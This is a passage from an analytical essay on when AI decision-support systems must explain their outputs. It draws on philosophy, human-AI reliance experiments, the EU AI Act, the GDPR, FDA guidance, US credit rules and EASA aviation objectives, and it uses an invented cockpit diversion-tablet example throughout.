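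In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues draw on evidence of this kind to argue that demanding the inner workings of an algorithm is a double standard. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but nobody asks for the brain processes behind it, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they want algorithms to come with the practical reasons that people give each other, for example that a driver would have qualified for cheaper insurance by driving less at night. Decisions with higher stakes should meet a higher standard, whether a person or a machine makes them.

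Researchers still disagree about how much the clothing study proves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it mistake what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper who mentions the fabric may be right about what they were thinking, even if the article's position led them to think it.

Günther and Kasirzadeh defended the double standard in 2022 with an example from aviation. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Its automatic stability system relied heavily on a single sensor, which sent a false reading of the aircraft's angle. The practical reason, that the system pushed the nose down because it registered the nose as too high, is true but leaves out the design fault that engineers had to find and fix. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that we can redesign software but not brains, so we are more responsible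 for how software decides. For some neural networks there may be no practical reason to give, because the features they compute don't correspond to anything we have words for.

The two sides are partly thinking of different readers. Investigators need the design explanation, but a crew fighting the controls could not have used an account of the software. As Zerilli and colleagues say, practical reasons are about the right level of explanation for users. But a captain can judge a dispatcher's reasons in ways that don't work on a tablet, such as by knowing what tired people get wrong. If the tablet's reasons are only as faithful as a shopper's, the captain is worse off with the tablet than with the dispatcher.

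### When a person makes the final decision

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. Even so, a system's accuracy tells us little about the outcome if a person stands between the two. Some arithmetic shows how large the gap can be. Suppose every case has one right answer. Let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right, *f* the share of its right outputs that the user follows, and *r* the share of its wrong outputs from which the user recovers the right answer. The share of correct final decisions is then

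*af* + (1 − *a*)*r*

If a system is right 85% of the time, and its users follow 95% of its right outputs but recover from only 10% of its wrong ones, 82% of their decisions will be correct. If a system that is right only 75% of the time keeps its users alert enough to recover from half of its errors, and they still follow 95% of its right outputs, 84% of their decisions will be correct.

These figures are invented, but an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a similar result. In 2022, as Buijsman reports, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse overall, spent less time and clicked less than those whose system was 75% accurate. Experience helped recruiters who had the weaker system, but among those who had the stronger one, the more experienced recruiters did worse, apparently because they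 were more inclined to rely on their own judgment.

Telling people how accurate a system is does not correct this very well. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, also in Buijsman's account, participants who had heard that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time. Those who had heard 60% still agreed 75% of the time. Halfway through, participants learned how the model had actually done:

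| Accuracy participants saw | How often they then agreed with the model |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 75% |
| 80% | 80–85% |
| 100% | 85–90% |

Both kinds of information moved people slightly in the right direction. Some participants may also have agreed with the model without relying on it, like the pilots who chose Casablanca, so we can't tell from the experiment how many errors participants accepted because of the model.

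People can also rely too little on a system. Participants in a study by Schemmer and colleagues gained nothing from an adviser that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly stuck to their own answers. Doctors may do the same with a system they can't interpret. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* treats clinicians' preference for interpretable systems as a reason to value interpretability, even where a black box would be more accurate.

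These results leave open whether people need explanations or only better-designed work, because Dell'Acqua varied the system's accuracy and not its explanations. His recruiters seem to have stopped making an effort, which an employer could address in other ways, for example by having them judge each candidate before they see the AI's assessment. Giving people more information can also make their work worse. Consultants at the firm BCG used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on business problems it was poor at. Their answers were 16% worse than those of colleagues without AI, and 29% worse if they had first had a short training session on how to use it.

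Buijsman admits that the usual explanation displays hardly improve people's decisions. He argues that they don't produce understanding either, since people who see them are no better at predicting what the system will do. The studies are therefore little evidence of what real understanding would achieve. He may be right, and a few experiments with explanations designed to make checking easier did reduce overreliance. But someone who buys a system can't just require "real understanding" and assume the system will provide it. The results refute the claim that accuracy is enough and support testing people and system together, but they don't show that adding an explanation will lead people to make good decisions with an accurate system. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better decisions in practice, outcomes give no reason to reject it.

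Explanations might still improve outcomes in the longer term by helping people correct the system. People can sometimes diagnose an error without an explanation. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the similar shape and colour made the cause fairly obvious. Subtler errors are harder to trace, and knowing the cause doesn't always help, because developers often have few ways to change a model's behaviour besides retraining it.

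### Reasons owed to the people affected

Some arguments for explanations don't depend on better outcomes. Buijsman collects several that concern the people affected by a decision. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanations on what she calls informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need to know the rules in order to pursue their goals under them, and the reasons for a decision in order to challenge mistakes. Bram Vaassen argues that opaque decisions make it harder for people to shape their own lives. Seth Lazar sees AI systems as a form of power over people. In his view, this power is legitimate in a democracy only if those who hold it can explain its use, even when they use it for the common good.

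If a bank rejects someone's loan application, publishing the system's purpose, error rates and known biases would help the applicant argue that banks shouldn't use the system, but it wouldn't help them much to argue that the bank got their case wrong. The applicant may accept every fact on file but object to what the bank inferred from those facts, and to do that they need to know what the inference was.

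These arguments are strong where a decision is about a person and there is time to contest it. They have less force in the cockpit, where the 170 passengers can't argue for Eastmere. But users often have to give other people the reasons for a decision, and if they can't find out why the system proposed something, they can only report that it did. The loan officer has to explain the decision to the applicant, and the captain may have to tell an inquiry why the aircraft flew past a nearer airport.

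### When people and systems share a task

The need for explanation is greater when a system acts as well as advises, because people then have to coordinate with it. In 2004 Gary Klein and colleagues argued that partners in a joint activity must be able to predict and redirect each other, and must maintain a shared understanding of what is going on. Matthew Johnson and colleagues later made this interdependence a starting point for design. For each task, designers work out what each partner must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other.

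Suppose the diversion system worked at EASA's Level 2B and had started the turn towards Northfield while the captain ran the hydraulic checklist. The captain now wants to go to Eastmere instead. Before redirecting the aircraft, the captain needs to know whether the system ranked Eastmere second because of hotels or because of a storm. The captain also needs to know what the system has already done, such as whether it has told air traffic control about the turn. If the system only gave advice, the captain could ignore the ranking and start again, but here the system's earlier choices have already changed the situation.

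Much of this is information about status, and it isn't obvious that the captain also needs explanations. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written largely with military operations in mind, distinguishes a live display of what a system is doing from a later account of why it did it. Its committee thinks that people under time pressure will decide mainly from the live display, and that explanations will mostly help them understand the system better next time. But the live display can include the system's reasoning and confidence, which count as explanations as the term is used here. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it sounds, since nobody expects a crew to read a long justification during an emergency.

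There is some evidence that short reasons help. The National Academies cite a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which adding a system's reasoning to a basic display increased correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Also showing the system's uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. Studies like this differ widely in what they display, so it is hard to tell which information helps. The National Academies also warn that explanations can increase trust without giving people any new information.

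A partner can be predictable without explaining anything. Crews work happily with equipment that always does the same thing. Without explanations, a system is harder to predict if it learns, because what the crew knew about it last month may no longer be true, and harder still if it chooses between many possible actions.

### Explaining the decision and not the system

Buijsman doesn't conclude that people should give up opaque systems in high-stakes work. He thinks that people must be able to explain the final decision, and that they can often do so without explaining the AI, provided that it has the right role. The role to avoid is one where the AI's output is more or less the decision itself and a person only checks it. He gives three examples of better ones:

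- In one hospital system, the AI doesn't say whether a patient has sepsis. It suggests hypotheses and further tests, and the doctors explain their diagnosis by the test results.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, in place of two radiologists. If either flagged a scan, the patient went on to further examination. This saved work and found more cancers.
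- At a health insurer, an AI system approves straightforward claims automatically. The rest go to an employee who assesses them without any AI help, so a person can explain every rejection.

This seems the most practical position in the debate, because it gives designers something to do when no faithful explanation is available. But the AI still has influence. Doctors can explain a diagnosis by the tests they ran, but if the system never suggested a different test, they may not be able to explain why nobody ran it. A woman whose scan only the AI flagged may ask why she has to come back, and the radiologist who saw nothing on it has no reason of their own to give her. The insurer's customers whose claims go to an employee presumably wait longer, and nobody can tell them why their claims were chosen. In each case the unexplained choice is less serious than the final decision, which is an improvement,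 but the designer should still check that it is minor enough to leave unexplained.

In the cockpit, the same approach would mean a tablet that shows landing margin, weather and flight time for each airport but doesn't rank them. The crew would choose for reasons they could explain afterwards. Choosing would also take longer, and they may not have enough time, since the checklist takes three of their four and a half minutes.

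### A procedure for deciding

Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it undermines efforts to make sure a system works beyond the setting in which it was developed, or to help clinicians and machines decide well together. This is a sensible way to think about explainability requirements in general, because it ties an explanation to something that would go wrong without it. A legal duty may already determine whether a system must explain itself, as the next section describes. Otherwise, the arguments above suggest four questions to ask about each use of a system.

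1. How much harm could a wrong output do before someone corrects it? If the harm is small and easy to undo, don't require explanations. Measure the error rate and keep measuring it.
2. How long does the user have? If a collision alarm leaves a pilot only seconds to act, no explanation can help with the decision. Require strong evidence of reliability, training beforehand and a record for investigators.
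3. Can the user check the answer in that time without knowing how the system reached it? If so, require whatever makes the check quick, like the picture of the runway with its corners marked. If not, require an explanation that shows what decided the output and what the system left out.
4. Who will have to justify the outcome, and to whom? If anyone will, they need a faithful explanation of the output or a role for the AI that lets them decide on grounds of their own.

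If the answers call for an explanation that the system can't give, the deployer should change the system's role, as Buijsman recommends. If that isn't possible, the opaque system is defensible only if nobody affected is owed reasons it can't supply, and if trials, not just accuracy on test data, show that people decide better with it than without it.

For the diversion system, the possible harm is grave, and the checklist gives the crew about 90 seconds to decide. In that time they could check one or two figures, such as the runway length at Northfield, but not a whole ranking. The captain is accountable for the choice. So the system should have to explain its proposal in a form the crew can understand within a few seconds. It should show that passenger handling put Northfield ahead, and point out any important information the ranking omits. The explanation "longer landing margin" would be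 true but would not meet this requirement. The system can save the full calculation for investigators.

Now suppose the same airline uses AI to sort staff expenses into categories such as taxis and meals. A mistake does little harm, and a clerk can correct it any time before the accounts close. The clerk checks the category against the receipt, which is also all the justification an auditor would want. Explanations would only slow the clerk down, so the airline should not require them. If it later used the same software to flag employees for suspected fraud, it should require explanations, because someone would have to tell those employees what the suspicion was based on.

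## What laws and regulators require

The law specifies who must explain what for some AI systems. In both the European Union and the United States, a bank that turns down a loan application must give the applicant reasons, even if it thinks its scoring system is too accurate to need explaining. An airline that uses AI to sort taxi receipts has to explain very little to its clerk. The rules come from product safety, data protection, medicine and lending, so they overlap in some places and leave gaps in others.

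### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Many medical devices fall into this group.

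The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reason was a delay in the harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A developer who follows them can presume its system complies with the law. In July 2026 the standards were still late, and so were many of the national authorities that will enforce the Act. The new dates are fixed, so developers may have to comply without the standards if these are delayed further.

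The Act's high-risk rules also exempt many older systems. If a system is on the market before the rules start to apply to it, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling identical copies. A private bank could therefore spend years using a credit-scoring system that went on sale in early 2027 without taking on the new duties. Developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A developer can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk despite being on the high-risk list, but it must document that assessment and register the system.

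The diversion system would come under aviation law instead. When the Commission makes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's technical requirements, including those on information and human oversight. EASA has proposed rules to do this. The technical requirements do not include the Act's duties for deployers.

The 2026 regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes systems used only for aspects of user assistance or convenience that don't affect safety, but it still includes any system whose failure would endanger people. The tablet should count, even though a developer might want to call it user assistance, because a ranking that sent a damaged aircraft to a half-closed runway would endanger everyone on board.

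### What developers must tell deployers

Suppose a bank buys a new credit-scoring system after December 2027. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the developer must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover:

- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
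- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people
- the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and read the system's logs

Most of this is transparency in the wider sense, not explanation. The developer must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a developer whose system explains nothing would apparently have nothing to report on this point. Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. An opaque system might fail this requirement, but the article does not specify how much a deployer has to understand.

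The bank receives the information, but Article 13 does not require it to show that information to the loan officer. The accuracy figure also describes only the system. The experiment with recruiters showed that people can make worse decisions with a more accurate system, so the bank could receive everything on the list and still not know how well its officers will decide.

### What the people overseeing a system must be able to do

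The Commission's text of *Article 14* addresses the loan officer's concerns more directly. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

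Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this last duty in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. They argue that its causes don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between developers and deployers. A developer can improve a display or add a warning, but the bank that deploys the system decides how many applications each officer must process in an hour.

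Awareness may also do little good. The pilots who followed the system to Hanover knew its limits in principle, and a short training session didn't help the consultants who used GPT-4. A developer that added the sentence "Users may rely too much on this system" could plausibly argue that it had met the wording of the duty, but there is little reason to expect the warning to change what an officer does.

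Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule requires people to carry out a check, rather than to have a particular state of mind. But EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

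The Commission's text of *Article 26* also sets duties for deployers. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. Deployers that use a system listed in Annex III to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people.

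"Necessary support" could be the most useful phrase in the article for users, because an officer with full authority to reject a score may still lack the time to examine it. The article does not specify how much time is enough.

The Act's training duty covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, and has applied since February 2025. It originally required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support AI literacy. The amended article states that they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, so an employer can comply by running a course even if staff learn little from it.

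### Knowing that one is dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required developers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice must come at the start of the first interaction and that professionals are entitled to it as well as consumers. Developers can leave it out if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

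The duty covers only systems built for a genuine two-way exchange, where the AI communicates directly with the person. A tablet that just displays a ranking would not need a notice. The duty also would not apply if a dispatcher read the tablet's proposal to the captain over the radio, although the captain might then mistake it for the dispatcher's own judgement.

The Commission says the notice will help people calibrate their trust, but the experiment by Reis and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Labelling medical advice as AI-made lowered people's trust in it but couldn't help them tell good advice from bad. People still have a good claim to know whether they are talking to a machine, however knowing affects their trust.

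### Explaining automated decisions to the people affected

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. This applies when an organisation makes a decision by automated means alone and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this amounts to a right to an explanation, a question lawyers had argued about for years.

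The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company replied that this was a trade secret. It did tell CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, although its assessment had led to the refusal.

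The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which means the explanation has to be faithful in the sense used here. If the company had assessed her using a different profile from the one it sent, it would have to explain how it reached the real result. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. The earlier check on Northfield's passenger-handling score works the same way.

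An expert in the Austrian proceedings wanted CK to receive enough information to verify what the company told her, including the formula, the value she got for each factor, and scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court did not make these disclosures a general requirement. CK therefore has a right to a faithful explanation but may not be able to check that she has received one.

A regulator or court may be able to check an explanation on a person's behalf. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Letting an authority or court decide seems a reasonable compromise, but few people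 would persist as long as CK, who had been in dispute with the company since at least 2019 over a ten-euro contract.

The right covers only decisions made entirely by automated means. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court held that producing a score can itself count as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. So a bank can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, this right may not apply.

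Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. The affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems on the Annex III list, except those in critical infrastructure, and does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the GDPR right is likely to overshadow Article 86. That may happen for fully automated decisions, but Article 86 offers more where a person has taken a real part in the decision.

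It is less clear when people can use Article 86. The 2026 regulation postponed the duties of developers and deployers but not Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the exemption for older systems seems to cover the whole Act, and every high-risk system now in use reached the market before the new dates. Affected people therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 until December 2027 at the earliest. They can already use the GDPR right, though the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 that were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

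### Medical software in the United States

American law doesn't require developers to make software that advises doctors explainable, but if they do, they may escape regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January.

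Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals, which rules out software that helps a doctor read a scan. It must work with medical information, and it must support health professionals, not patients. The fourth criterion, described in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, concerns explanation. The developer must intend the software to let professionals "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient.

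To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends stating the software's intended use, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs, and describing in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This list, which Frier Levitt summarises, again mostly covers transparency about the system in general. But the software should also give the professional relevant information about the individual patient, including what is not known, as an article in the National Law Review notes. This is valuable because the pilots bound for Hamburg might have chosen differently if the screen had shown "traffic at Hanover: not considered" as they were deciding.

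The FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as less likely to be exempt from regulation as a device. Its 2022 guidance put this restriction under the third criterion for exemption, and the 2026 guidance moves it to the fourth because a professional in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* shows that the restriction remains, although some readers thought the FDA had dropped it. In one of the FDA's own examples, software that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is still a device.

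This reading of the criterion is sensible, because an explanation that nobody has time to use should not excuse a developer from showing that its product works. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said when a decision becomes time-critical. Doctors make urgent decisions all day, and a developer can't easily tell whether software for a patient who may deteriorate overnight supports a time-critical decision.

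The FDA has also moved its concern about automation bias to the fourth criterion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency still supports this concern with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute, published before smartphones were common. That criticism of the guidance is fair, but newer evidence, such as the studies of pilots and recruiters, supports the concern.

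An opaque system can still be sold as a medical device, and the FDA can then require evidence of its safety and effectiveness. This is close to what London proposed. The weakness is in the fourth criterion, which depends on what the developer intends. Software can therefore meet it without a trial showing that doctors actually review the basis of its recommendations or catch more errors when they do.

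### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses a consumer, it must either give the specific reasons or say that the consumer can request them within 60 days.

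Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary adds that if the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored. The lender can't substitute a more natural reason, even if the applicant won't see what the real one has to do with repaying a loan. An equivalent rule for the cockpit would not allow "longer landing margin" as an explanation.

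The notice can still give very little detail. The lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's stay was too short, or how much longer would have been enough. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. In Europe, CK could expect to learn more about how the company used her data, but an American applicant doesn't have to show that a machine made the decision. A lender must give the same reasons whether it used a neural network or a loan officer's judgement, so the rule avoids the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues complained of.

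In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty as other lenders to explain adverse credit decisions, and that they can't excuse themselves by saying they don't understand their own models. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance, but the duty would remain because it comes from the statute and the regulation. Lenders can therefore use a model only if they can faithfully explain its decisions.

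### Whom the rules protect

The rules divide fairly clearly between those that help the person using a system and those that help the person subject to its decisions.

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Applies from | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer owes deployer instructions and a system it can interpret | December 2027 or August 2028 | Both, through the deployer |
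| AI Act, Article 14 | Developer owes deployer a system that people can oversee | December 2027 or August 2028 | Both |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer owes overseers training and support, and owes workers and affected persons notice | December 2027 or August 2028 | Both |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Developer owes people notice that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | User |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer owes affected person an explanation of the decision | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice | Affected person |
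| GDPR | Organisation behind an automated decision owes affected person an explanation of its logic | 2018 | Affected person |
| FDA's fourth criterion | Developer shows professional the basis of a recommendation, to avoid device regulation | Now; current guidance from January 2026 | User directly, patient indirectly |
| US credit rules | Lender owes applicant specific reasons for refusal | Now | Affected person |

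The clearest rights to an explanation belong to the people affected by a decision, who usually receive the explanation afterward. A loan officer who uses a scoring system has no equivalent right to know why it scored an applicant badly. The officer may still benefit from the applicant's right, because a bank that must give the real reasons for a refusal has to get them from its system. But the bank can do this after the officer has acted, when the reasons may help the applicant challenge the refusal but are too late to help the officer avoid it.

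Organizations can meet most of these rules by supplying information, and few of the rules require them to show that the information helps. The GDPR and the American credit rules require explanations to reflect accurately how a decision was made, which is more than many systems offer, but neither requires a company to test whether people understand the explanations. A developer can comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act without checking whether people's trust in the system now better matches its reliability.

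Article 14 comes closest to requiring proof, because people must be able to oversee the system "effectively" and the developer's technical documentation must demonstrate compliance. A developer might submit a description of its warning messages, or a trial in which loan officers caught most of the system's errors. Only the trial is evidence of effective oversight, but it is unclear from the article whether the description would be enough. Harmonised standards could settle this, and Laux and Ruschemeier propose that they refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. Until then, a deployer that wants a trial will have to ask for it in the contract.

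## Stating who must be told what, and when

If the airline's contract requires only that the diversion system "shall be explainable", the developer can cite the line "longer landing margin" as an explanation and claim to have complied. The airline would struggle to prove otherwise, because the clause doesn't specify who has to understand what, or how quickly.

EASA's 2024 concept paper breaks explainability down into numbered objectives that a developer can work through one at a time. The objectives are for aviation, but few of them depend on aircraft, so they are a useful model for other fields. They also fit the invented case closely, because one of EASA's examples of a Level 1B system, where a person decides with the system's support, is an assistant that proposes a diversion.

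### Separate requirements for users and engineers

EASA defines two sets of objectives. Operational explainability covers what users need while they work. Development and post-operation explainability covers what engineers, certifiers and investigators need before and after operation.

The developer must document how it explains the model to engineers and certifiers. It must also build the system to indicate its confidence in each output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty. The system must monitor whether its inputs stay within its operational design domain, the range of conditions the developer specified.

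For investigators, the developer must provide a way to record and retrieve the system's inputs and outputs and the order in which they occurred. The recording should also show when communication between the system and the crew broke down, and on an aircraft it must survive a crash. The airline's safety staff can also use recordings from ordinary flights to see how crews use the system, and the developer can use them to check whether the system's inputs are drifting away from the conditions the developer expected.

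Pilots need some of the information that engineers have. EASA wants users to learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act, and to be trained in what to do when the monitoring raises a warning. For the crew with the hydraulic failure, this information could matter more than the reason for the ranking. If the developer tested the system only on undamaged aircraft, the landing margins on the screen may be wrong, and the pilots should know that before they compare airports.

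### Content, detail, timing and validity

The operational objectives start with a sorting exercise. For each output that bears on the user's task, the developer works out how much explanation it needs (EXP-10). The distance to Northfield may need none, while the ranking needs a good deal. Explanations must then be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and relevant (EXP-12). EASA considers an explanation relevant if the user can judge from it whether the decision is appropriate, and suggests six things it might contain:

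| Possible content | What the tablet might show |
|---|---|
| The goal | "Ranked for safety, time and passenger care" |
| Assumptions and context from development | "Weights chosen for undamaged aircraft" |
| The usual way of reasoning | The four criteria and their weights |
| Circumstances the system analysed | Crosswind and runway length at each airport |
| Trade-offs between operations, cost and risk | "Passenger handling outweighs nine minutes' flying" |
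| Sources of data | "Weather from 14:05, runway notices from 13:10" |

These are only suggestions, so a developer could show the goal and the sources but leave out the trade-off. That display should fail the test of relevance, because a crew can't judge this proposal without knowing that hotels and buses outweighed flight time.

The amount of detail in an explanation should suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general level of trust in the system (EXP-13). In an emergency, the explanation should be short. If the level of detail is adjustable, users should be able to set it themselves (EXP-14). Most of this is sensible, but adjusting detail to trust is risky. EASA reasons that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while people who don't may want more. A developer who followed this reasoning would give the least information to the crews who trust the system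 most, including some who trust it too much.

The developer must also define when explanations are available (EXP-15) and let users ask for more (EXP-16). Some explanation can come before the flight, during training. EASA calls this "latent explainability", because pilots later rely on their training to work out why the system did something. Other explanations should come just before the system acts. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because the aircraft will then fly differently.

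The guidance is less clear about emergencies. In the passage on timing, EASA sees "no need or benefit" in real-time explanations when a situation is time-critical, but in the passage on detail it asks for more concise explanations as situations become more time-critical. The passages could both be right if the first is about a collision alarm and the second about a diversion. A developer can't tell from the word "time-critical" which passage applies, so a requirement should give the time in seconds.

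EASA covers validity in a single sentence, which says that the developer should ensure that the explanation is valid for each relevant output (EXP-17). It suggests ways to demonstrate content, detail and timing, but not validity. If "valid" means faithful, "longer landing margin" fails this objective more clearly than any other. The airline and the developer would have to agree on a test themselves, such as the earlier check with equal landing-margin scores.

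Several of these objectives require the developer to define something without specifying what a good definition would be. A regulator whose rules must cover both radio tuning and landing aids can hardly be more specific. But a developer can comply by supplying a weak definition, so whoever buys or approves the system needs to check the actual values.

### Systems that propose and argue

EASA has further objectives for systems that share a task with people at Level 2. The diversion system doesn't have to meet them, but some are worth borrowing:

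- If procedures require someone to validate the system's decision, the system should ask the user for a cross-check (HF-04), as one pilot now checks another.
- If a busy user has settled on a poor plan, the system should propose a better one with reasons, and be able to deal with a rejection (HF-05).
- After a failure, it should share its diagnosis, the root cause, a way to resolve the problem and the likely consequences. It should also respond to arguments from the user (HF-06).
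- If time is short, it should detect poor decisions and alert the user (HF-07). Possible signs include stress in the user's voice.
- It should propose alternatives and support its positions (HF-08).

A system can support almost any position with true statements that favour it, such as "longer landing margin" for Northfield. A requirement based on HF-08 should therefore restrict the system to the factors that decided the ranking. It should also require it to state the strongest point against the proposal, which here is the nine extra minutes in a damaged aircraft.

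Under HF-15, a system must provide information about its capabilities and limitations, but only if it uses spoken natural language. EASA reasons that human-like conversation can make people expect too much. However, the pilots who chose Hanover relied too much on a table, so there is a good case for applying HF-15 to any interface.

### What is binding so far

The concept paper that sets out these objectives is guidance, not binding law, though EASA may refer to it when setting conditions for approving a particular project. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). The comment period closed in March 2026. In September the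 proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses, according to the aviation journalist Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on the 2024 concept paper, so the objectives above will probably survive in some form. The agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal would also rule out systems that keep learning in service. Developers could change a model only through controlled, documented updates. Until the next update, crews could rely on what they had learned about the ranking. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants firmer limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical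 work.

EASA's June draft of the concept paper's third issue extends to Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge. The draft still separates operational from development explainability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the draft's opening chapters by the anonymous blogger mefby. Level 3 makes operational explainability harder to specify. In the 2024 paper, EASA already expected that someone supervising several aircraft remotely would need enough explanation to know when to override one. If there is no user, only the requirements to explain the system to engineers and investigators remain.

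An airline that signs a contract now can make the objectives binding on its supplier. It should specify which issue of the concept paper it is using, because the wording and numbering may change.

### What people ask for

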